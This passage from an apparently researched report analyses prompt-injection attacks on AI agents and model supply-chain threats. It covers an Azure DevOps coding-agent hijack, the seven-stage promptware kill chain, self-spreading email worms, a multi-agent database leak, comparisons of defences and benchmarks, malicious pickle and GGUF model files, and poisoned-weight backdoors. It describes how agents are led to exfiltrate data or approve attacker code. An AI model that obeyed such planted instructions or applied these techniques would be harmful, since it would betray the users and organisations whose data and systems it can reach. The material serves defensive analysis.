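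The attacker in this scenario has an account with access to one project and borrows the wider access of a more senior reviewer. Underhill (2026) describes this wider access as the developer's permissions in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. A rule against contacting unknown websites would not have helped, because the comment stays inside Azure DevOps, where the attacker can read it. A token restricted to the project under review would have blocked the release in Payments, but the agent could still have approved the attacker's own code.

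Microsoft had already set up the tool server to put markers around some untrusted text so that the model could recognise it as data. The markers covered wiki pages and the output of release pipelines, but not pull request descriptions. They might not have stopped the attack, but leaving them out here was an ordinary oversight. Companies that add this type of defence should list every route by which text reaches the model.

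This too was a demonstration, and it started with a person asking for a review. Many teams now start reviews automatically when a pull request arrives, so an attacker targeting them would not have to wait for someone to request one. Microsoft's security team had acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report, but when Secure.com published its article on 22 July, Microsoft had released no fix and the flaw had no CVE identifier.

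### Attacks that persist and spread

In both cases, the planted instruction takes full effect in a single session. Brodt and colleagues argue that many attacks now go further and resemble malware, and they call the text that drives such attacks promptware. They propose a seven-stage version of the "kill chain", which security teams use to divide an intrusion into stages so that they can try to interrupt it at each one.

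| Stage | What happens | A documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | An email that Copilot retrieves |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or system prompt forbids | Role-play in an email to an assistant |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out which data and tools it can reach | A research attack on a model-driven application in 2024 |
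| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | False entries in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | The system keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | ChatGPT reading commands from a GitHub page |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | An email assistant copying the text into outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | Theft of files, or a transfer of funds |

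Some stage names mean something different in promptware than in conventional attacks. Privilege escalation normally gives an intruder more rights on a computer, but in promptware it leaves the agent's rights unchanged and makes the model comply with requests to misuse them. Reconnaissance usually comes before a break-in, but in promptware it comes afterwards, when the attacker has the model examine its surroundings. Many attacks skip this stage because the attacker already knows the product.

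A planted instruction can persist in two ways. An email planted in the invoice assistant's mailbox takes effect again whenever a clerk's question triggers a search that retrieves it. A false entry in an assistant's long-term memory loads into every later session, whatever the subject. Command and control requires some form of persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. In October 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used both by planting an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to check a GitHub page for new instructions. The attacker could then change the instructions at any time without sending the victim anything else.

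The clearest example of a planted instruction spreading is Morris II, a research worm from March 2024. It arrived as an email to an AI email assistant and made the assistant copy the planted text into its replies, which could then infect any recipient with a similar assistant. Suppliers' AI systems could infect the invoice assistant in the same way through genuine correspondence, and it could infect them if clerks sent the drafts it wrote.

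Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their counts of cases with at least four stages do not agree. The abstract gives at least 21, the introduction gives at least 15, and the breakdown by period adds up to 22 (seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 and January 2026). None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages, and no case had more than five.

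An attack with four stages can be simpler than that count suggests. All 36 cases include initial access and some final action, and all but three include privilege escalation. The fourth stage is often persistence, which the classification counts whenever planted text is stored in a mailbox or document store. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack on this basis. Only two cases include command and control through the model itself, which would be a much stronger sign of malware-like behaviour.

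The selection also limits what the trend can show. Brodt and colleagues call the cases prominent but give no search procedure or criteria for inclusion. Most are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to publish longer and more striking attacks each year. The products also gained memory and more tools over the same period. The paper's example of a first real financial loss comes from a public game in which players paid to try to talk an AI agent called Freysa into transferring its prize money. One succeeded in November 2024 and won $47,000. The 36 cases are good evidence that long attacks on commercial products are possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often anyone carries them out.

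### One planted text, several agents

Many companies divide work between agents, with an orchestrator that assigns parts of the user's request to specialised agents. This might limit how far an attack spreads, since each specialist has few tools and knows little about the others. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMNI-LEAK* with an orchestrator and two specialists, one that queried a staff database and one that sent emails.

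The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. Ordinary access control prevented the database agent from opening or even detecting the private table unless the user had the necessary rights. An attacker without those rights therefore could not get the numbers by asking for them, however they worded the request.

The attacker instead put a planted instruction in the public table, in the field for a department's name. Later, a user with full rights asked an innocent question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the social security numbers with the user's rights, and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator then called the email agent to send them. Access control worked as designed, because every query ran on behalf of someone entitled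 to make it.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions, one using knowledge of the database's structure and one without it. They tested each version with five innocent questions and three database sizes, running every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct data went to the correct address. The table shows the average number of user requests per successful theft, as a range across the three databases.

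| Model in all three agents | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 1,500 runs | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these particular texts, but the experiment's findings about structure should last longer. Keeping the database's layout secret helped only a little. The choice of model for each role mattered more. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other two agents, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 requests. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it on, so the orchestrator never saw the suspicious wording. With the roles reversed, the attack never succeeded in most configurations,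 and in the worst it succeeded once in 84 requests. A company that saves money by using a cheap model to read outside text and an expensive one to supervise it may be safer if it swaps the two.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on where the data was to be sent. In a version without the email agent, the planted instruction was to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. As in the Azure DevOps case, this safer-looking destination was inside the company's own systems. With an orchestrator and a database agent, Claude Sonnet 4 failed about once in 78 runs on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training had led it to treat unfamiliar email addresses as suspicious, though they did not test this.

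Low success rates matter less when the planted text stays in place. If each request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one request in 500 succeeds, the chance of at least one success reaches about 63 per cent after 500 requests. Naik and colleagues calculate that a company of 100 people could leak data within five days at that rate, assuming every employee has access to the private table and makes one request a day that brings up the planted text. With ten such employees, it would take 50 days, which is still a short time for text in a database field that nobody has a reason to inspect.

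### What attackers have actually done

There is much less evidence about criminals' use of these attacks than evidence from researchers. Google measured a 32 per cent rise in malicious injected content on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, and judged the attacks it found to be mostly unsophisticated. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has also detected planted instructions on live websites. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents in this way. Ready-made tools would let people without much skill use techniques that researchers have already worked out.

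A malicious web page causes a breach only if an agent reads it, the model follows its instructions and the agent has access to data or actions that are useful to an attacker. Many of these pages may never reach such an agent, so a rise in planted text doesn't measure successful breaches. Measurements of the public web also miss emails, shared documents and private pull requests, which are the channels that matter most to the invoice assistant and the coding agents in Azure DevOps. Breaches have happened, including the compromise of the coding tool Cline, which began with a planted instruction and ended as a supply-chain attack.

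The small number of confirmed breaches is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack of this kind leaves little evidence. To discover the theft of the manufacturer's correspondence, someone would have to compare what the assistant did with what the clerk asked for.

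## How well models and filters resist planted instructions

The theft of the manufacturer's correspondence began when a model followed an instruction written in white text in an email. The best current models ignore most such instructions. Developers train them to do this, and companies add protection by marking outside text or screening it with separate classifiers. It is hard to tell from published percentages how well these defences work. In 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0, 2 or 10 per cent of the time depending on who ran the test.

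### Training the model

OpenAI and other model makers train their models to rank instructions by source. The system prompt ranks above the user's message, and both rank above emails, web pages and tool results. Trainers write conversations in which these sources conflict, then reward the model for following the higher-ranking one. For the invoice assistant, such a conversation might include an email asking for last month's correspondence, and trainers would reward the model for checking the invoice and ignoring the request.

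In adversarial training, developers search, by hand or with another model, for planted instructions that the current model wrongly follows. They add these to the training data with the correct response, retrain the model and search again.

Both methods make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but neither prevents it. The model learns roughly what attacks look like, and an attacker can write something that looks different, such as the false order total in Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' refund case.

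OpenAI's own figures suggest that indirect attacks are much harder to resist than direct ones. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 per cent of direct attacks on its ranking of instructions and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. It therefore failed against about one in 10,000 direct attacks, compared with one in 35 indirect ones.

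### Marking and rewriting outside text

A company that rents its model cannot retrain it, but it controls how the host presents outside text to the model. Spotlighting, a 2024 technique, alters that text, for example by putting an unusual character between the words, and tells the model never to obey anything in that form. Other methods repeat the user's request after the outside text or reword the text to break up the attacker's phrasing.

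*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six lightweight defences in a simulated bank from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. The 576 test cases combined 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and four styles of planted text. An attack counted as a hijack whenever the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. The table gives the results for Qwen-3-14B, the most resistant of the nine open models tested.

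| Defence | How it works | Hijack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.9% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 83.0% |
| Model as judge | Uses a language model to look for an attack | 83.9% |
| Warning | Tells the model to distrust outside text | 86.3% |
| Keyword filter | Looks for phrases typical of injections | 86.5% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the outside text | 86.8% |
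| Spotlighting | Changes the look of the outside text | 88.7% |

Results were worse with every defence. The increase with the sandwich defence was six cases out of 576, which could easily be chance, but with spotlighting it was 39. Zhu and colleagues think the added material distracts the model. That may be right for spotlighting and warnings, but it is a strange explanation for a keyword filter, which should only remove text.

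These are small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all are well behind the ones companies now rent. With no defence, more than 97 per cent of attacks succeeded against two others in the study, Qwen-2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, so a defence could hardly have made them do worse. The experiment is weak evidence that spotlighting would hurt a strong model, but better evidence that a company should test a defence on the model it will protect, because a technique that sounds harmless can make attacks more likely to succeed.

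The same researchers had more success with a probe of the model's internal activations. On Qwen-3-14B it caught 97 per cent of hijacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when it read the activations as the outside text arrived, but only 53 per cent when it read them as the model was writing the tool call. They trained and tested the probe on the same four styles of attack, so nobody knows how well it would detect others. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a hosted model does not normally have.

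### Filters around the model

An input filter checks outside content before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer or tool call. Most of these filters are classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The EchoLeak attack got past both kinds in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A newer approach checks whether outside text caused the action the agent is about to take. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent each time a tool returns something. It reruns the model's next decision several times without carrying anything out, sometimes with the original content and sometimes with a cleaned version. If the model chooses to send an email only when given the original, that content probably caused the choice. AgentSentry then removes whatever resembles an instruction, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue.

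The method blocked every attack on AgentDojo with three different models, while the strongest rival defence for each model let through between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent. Agents still completed 76 per cent of their tasks while under attack. The method requires extra model calls at every step, and it works better against planted commands than against false information. An invoice is supposed to affect the payment, so the method would probably treat an inflated total as a fact and leave it in.

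AgentSentry raised false alarms in 2.1 to 5.2 per cent of harmless cases. An office that gave its agents 1,000 harmless tasks a day would get 21 to 52 false alarms daily, very likely many more than the number of real attacks. A false alarm disrupts work less if the filter cleans the text than if it blocks the task, but most filters block. Staff who get several false warnings a day also learn to click through them. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) argues that defences have other drawbacks that the two usual measures, attack success and task completion, don't capture.

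### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions.

How often planted instructions succeed depends partly on the type of task. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempted attacks failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

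The number of attempts matters just as much. By the 200th attempt on the graphical interface, the attack success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A vendor could truthfully quote 0, 17.8, 57.1 or 78.6 per cent for the same model.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) justify the second requirement in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on the grounds that users tend to see only an agent's final response. This requirement lowers the measured success rate, but the attacks that still count are the ones a company would be least likely to notice. Zhu and colleagues would have counted an agent as hijacked as soon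 as it called the wrong tool, even if it told the user.

Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. The vendor Alice tested eight leading models on 147 attacks set in seven industries, and *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports that every model failed in most of them. Other tests from the same summer found failure rates in the low single digits for leading models. The headline figures don't show how much of that gap comes from harder attacks and how much from looser scoring. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that adapts its attacks and isolates one variable at a time. Wider use of such methods would make results from different testers much easier to compare.

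### Attacks written for the defence

Many published defences looked excellent because their inventors tested them on old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers, and got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. Gradient descent requires the model's weights, which someone attacking a hosted model lacks, but the other three methods require only the ability to submit inputs and see the results.

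Attacks of this kind are called adaptive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, also concluded from its own experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, even for systems that already handle known attacks.

A case from August 2026 shows how much results can differ between a fixed set of tests and an attack written for one target. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios against it ten times each, and none succeeded. Johann Rehberger then wrote an attack specifically for Auto Mode, which worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. Heaton (2026) points out in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that this attack never told the model to do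 anything harmful. The firm's 720 runs are good evidence about the 72 scenarios it tested, but they don't set an upper limit on the success rate of a new attack.

Skilled people do not always get such results. In the Gray Swan competition, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios and could revise their attacks as they went. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most attempts were presumably experiments used to develop better attacks, so these rates are a better measure of how much work a successful attack takes than of how well a finished one performs.

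### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, has published one of the widest recent comparisons, *FrontierBreach*. It starts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and adds attacks modelled on ones the firm's researchers have found in the real world. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker may try to steal data, encrypt files for ransom or tamper with a system. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before it acts.

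Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Carbon, in 2.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 7.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 per cent for Grok 4.5. The average over the first 21 models was 34.9 per cent.

The margins of error are wide at the top of the list. Every published rate matches a whole number out of 210, rounded, which suggests 210 results per model. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4 per cent would then be five successful attacks, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4.3 per cent would be nine. PromptArmor's 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 4.6 per cent for Carbon and from 3.8 to 11.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The order of neighbouring models is therefore a weak basis for a company to choose between them, but chance could not plausibly explain the gap between these models and Grok 4.5.

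PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". In this kind of testing, that usually means the rate is the share of cases in which at least one of five attempts worked. The label would also fit a test that ran each case five times and averaged the results, and the figure of 210 is consistent with 42 cases run five times each. If the label has its usual meaning, the success rate of a single attempt is well below the published figure. If the results are averages, the published figure is the single-attempt rate, but the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because five runs of one case provide less information than five different cases would.

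PromptArmor benefits commercially when buyers are worried, and the first advantage it lists for its benchmark is "leading ASR on frontier models". If its researchers kept the attacks that worked best, the results show how models perform against a well-prepared attacker, which is reasonable to measure. The ranking would be less reliable if they had refined the attacks on only some of the models.

### Whether newer models are safer

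FrontierBreach includes several pairs of models from the same developer.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 22.4% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
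| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

The first four improved by far more than the margin of error, although some of these pairs also differ in size or product line, which may explain part of the gain. The changes at Alibaba and Z.ai are too small to be meaningful. Moonshot's model got worse, and the confidence intervals for its two versions do not overlap. By this measure, a company that upgraded from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro and kept its other settings would have become easier to attack. Newer versions are usually safer, but buyers still need to check each release.

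The laboratories' own results also mostly show newer models resisting attacks better. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's July 2026 system card, attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. No attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios against browser agents running Opus 5. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's April card, reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos Preview on a different Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios, compared with about 18 per cent against Opus 4.6.

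In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the external test of indirect injection. However, the same document reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not an injection test, but an attacker's email could make such a claim, for example that the department head has approved a payment.

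PromptArmor's 10.0 per cent for Opus 5 and Anthropic's zero are compatible because the two tests used different tasks and attacks. The newer Fable 5.2 also scored 10.0 per cent on PromptArmor's test. Anthropic's progress on the benchmarks it reports has not obviously carried over to that test.

### A hundred attempts

Small rates add up over repeated attacks, as they did in the OMNI-LEAK experiments. At 2.4 per cent per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

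$$1-(1-0.024)^{100}\approx 0.91$$

or 91 per cent. At 10 per cent, 20 attempts would be enough for an 88 per cent chance. Both sums treat FrontierBreach's figures as rates for a single attempt. If the figures already allow for five attempts, then 100 attempts make only 20 groups of five, and the chance at 2.4 per cent falls to about 38 per cent. For 20 attempts at 10 per cent, it falls to about 34 per cent.

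Real attempts are not independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99 per cent by the 25th attempt. Anthropic measured 78.6 per cent after 200. This is probably because success rates vary widely between combinations of task and text, with some attacks succeeding almost at once and others failing however often the attacker tries.

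In an extreme case, an attack might always succeed in one of a benchmark's 42 scenarios and always fail in the other 41. The average success rate would be 2.4 per cent, and someone who picked a scenario at random and repeated it 100 times would still have only a 2.4 per cent chance of success. Variation in success rates between scenarios always brings the total below the figure from the formula, so 91 per cent is too high for an attacker who keeps resending the same email.

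But an attacker who found the one weak scenario would succeed every time. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and they can make most of those attempts in private before they email the manufacturer. For an attacker who has done this, the formula gives a figure that is too low, and the average rate on a benchmark is nearly irrelevant. Rehberger's attack is a fair example, because the published rate for its target was zero.

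An attacker testing privately does not know the manufacturer's system prompt, its filters or exactly what the clerk will ask, so a text that works nine times in ten in those tests may work much less often against the manufacturer's system. Companies can make attacks a little less reliable by keeping such details secret, though hiding the database's layout helped only modestly in the OMNI-LEAK experiments.

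### How low is low enough

There are good reasons to be encouraged by the falling success rates. An attacker who needs ten attempts on average at a 10 per cent success rate needs a thousand at 0.1 per cent. Failed attempts leave behind emails that staff may notice and filter makers can learn from, and a model provider may close an account that is used repeatedly to test injections. Most criminals prefer easy work, and the attacks Google found on the web were mostly crude, the kind that training handles best. If successful attacks keep getting harder to carry out, most companies may never face one.

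The opposing view is that any attack success rate above zero is unacceptable where an attacker can retry freely. No one would buy a database that executed commands hidden in one malicious username in a thousand. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and the invoice assistant's mailbox accepts any number of them from strangers. An attacker with no particular target can also send the same text to 10,000 companies, once each, and at a success rate of 0.1 per cent would expect about ten successes.

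Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different systems. At a success rate of half a per cent, 200 planted emails a year would produce an average of one successful attack a year. If the assistant can only draft replies for a clerk to check, the result is probably a strange paragraph that the clerk deletes. If the assistant can schedule payments, the result may be an inflated invoice for £50,000, and a model that fails half as often would still lose that sum every other year on average. The manufacturer also has no good way to estimate how many planted emails will arrive. A low attack success rate is worth having for the payment tool, but it would be reckless to let the tool's safety depend on it.

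## Compromised model files and poisoned weights

The attacks described so far use text to mislead a model that works as its maker intended. An attacker can also tamper with a model before a company downloads it. The manufacturer faces this risk with the small model it runs on its own server to turn scanned invoices into text. Suppose the model came from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone with an account can share models.

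A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that attackers can tamper with either. Malicious code in the download can run as soon as the server loads the file, and could then copy suppliers' attachments or search for access tokens before the model has read a single invoice. Poisoned weights affect the decisions people make with the model rather than the computer itself. The manufacturer's model might read every invoice correctly except those with a certain slogan in the footer, and report a higher total for those. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but poisoned weights contain only numbers, as all weights do.

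### Why loading a model can run code

Python programs often save data with a built-in module called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. Some complicated objects need an instruction that calls a function. An attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it during loading. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has traditionally saved them as compressed pickle files.

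The safetensors format removes this path. A safetensors file has a header that lists the model's tensors (its blocks of numbers) and their locations, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the loader also rejects a file unless its listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker cannot attach a program at the end. Loaders for GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer, are less strict and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can hide a program there, but it does not run unless something else extracts and starts it.

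### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, a firm that sells malware detection, reported two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The firm called the technique nullifAI. Each model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands.

Hugging Face used Picklescan, which searches pickle files for blacklisted functions. The attacker had compressed the models in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why Picklescan missed them. The researchers also found that Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reaches it. The pickle data in both models broke off shortly after the malicious instructions, so Python would run those instructions before it reached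 the break.

In a test, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, and a copy damaged by one extra byte near the end. Python wrote the text from both files before stopping with an error on the damaged copy. Picklescan gave a security warning for the intact file but only an error for the damaged one.

The unusual compression also prevented PyTorch's default function from loading the two models, so people who tried to load them in the normal way were probably safe. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept. The finding is strong evidence that the scanner failed, but only weak evidence that anyone was harmed. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to recognise threats in broken files. This did not solve the problem with blacklists. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security firm, had already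 found functions that could run code but were not on the list.

### What a safe format leaves open

Some models need code that the standard loading libraries lack, so the publisher adds Python files to the model repository and names them in a configuration file. Hugging Face's main library runs those files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. With the setting on, the format of the weights offers no protection against malicious code in those files, because that code can run before the library reads any weights.

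ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that the security firm JFrog found in November. An AI agent published a fake Llama model containing code that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

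Leaving custom code disabled helps only if the library enforces that setting. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Nearly two months earlier, Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, had reported another flaw that let malicious models run code. A company therefore has to keep its loading software up to date even if it accepts only safetensors files.

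Models also come with a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. GGUF files contain the template, while safetensors models keep it in a separate file. Many runtimes execute templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but a template can still add text the user never sees to the context window.

Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. One account, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, after the last tensor in two models. Their templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker changed them so that the model began every answer with a command. Pasting the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would extract the trojan from the model file and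 start it. The other account, timdedid, published three models. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their templates added a fake system directive for any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script.

Pickle scanners and antivirus software raised no alert on these files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026). Picklescan has improved since nullifAI, but the improvement did not help it detect malicious text in a template. Düzgün has released a free tool that checks templates and trailing data.

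The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, but that is not a count of victims, despite the title of Düzgün's article. One person can download a model several times, loading the files does no harm by itself, and anyone who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November has the trojan but not the template containing instructions for users to start it.

### When a publisher's name changes hands

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name. In September 2025 Unit 42 reported that after a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that fetch by name will receive it. Unit 42 calls this "model namespace reuse".

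Deleting an account may attract attention, because programs that need its models fail until someone takes over the name. The change is harder to notice if the models are transferred first. Suppose one dental-imaging firm buys another, moves the acquired firm's models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old model names, so the programs keep working. If an attacker registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the redirect stops and the same requests return the attacker's model.

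Unit 42 showed that this could affect companies that never used Hugging Face directly. Google's Vertex AI catalogue offered Hugging Face models, some from publishers that no longer existed. Google still marked these as verified, which meant only that Vertex could run them. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through Vertex. This gave them access to the container running the model, but only limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the endpoint serving the model. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, and vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects.

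Google now scans its Vertex catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment, as SC Media also reported. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it described no change by either and wrote that the risk remained. Customers can protect themselves by pinning a model to one exact version, since a new owner cannot reproduce that version's hash with different contents, or by keeping their own copy.

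A new owner could also upload a safetensors file that contains poisoned weights but no malicious code. Neither a safe format nor a malware scanner would protect against this.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when a trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as

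$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger. The model follows its normal behaviour, $p^{b}$, until the trigger appears, then switches to the behaviour the attacker chose, $p^{t}$. No matter how many tests a company runs without the trigger, it will see only $p^{b}$.

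The templates from timdedid also waited for a trigger, but anyone could read them, and they left the weights unchanged. Prompt injection also differs from a backdoor in the weights, because it works only if the model follows the planted text. A backdoor's trigger only has to be present, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it. Early triggers were often strange words or strings of characters that stood out in ordinary text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents send out private data through their tools, describes a move towards triggers that blend in with legitimate requests.

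Someone who publishes a model controls all of its training and can insert a backdoor directly. An outsider can try to insert one by contaminating the training data, which model makers collect largely from the public web.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that such an outsider needs about the same number of poisoned documents to attack a large model as a small one. Their team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, so larger models, which train on more data, would take more documents to poison.

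The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to learn a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

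The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length under the older assumption of 0.1 per cent.

The researchers found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Companies that fine-tune models on examples from contractors therefore can't rely on good examples to dilute a few hundred bad ones.

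The experiments do not show that 250 web pages could backdoor a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it immediately after initial training. Model makers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive this. Additional training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Earlier work at Anthropic found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers had inserted those backdoors after initial training.

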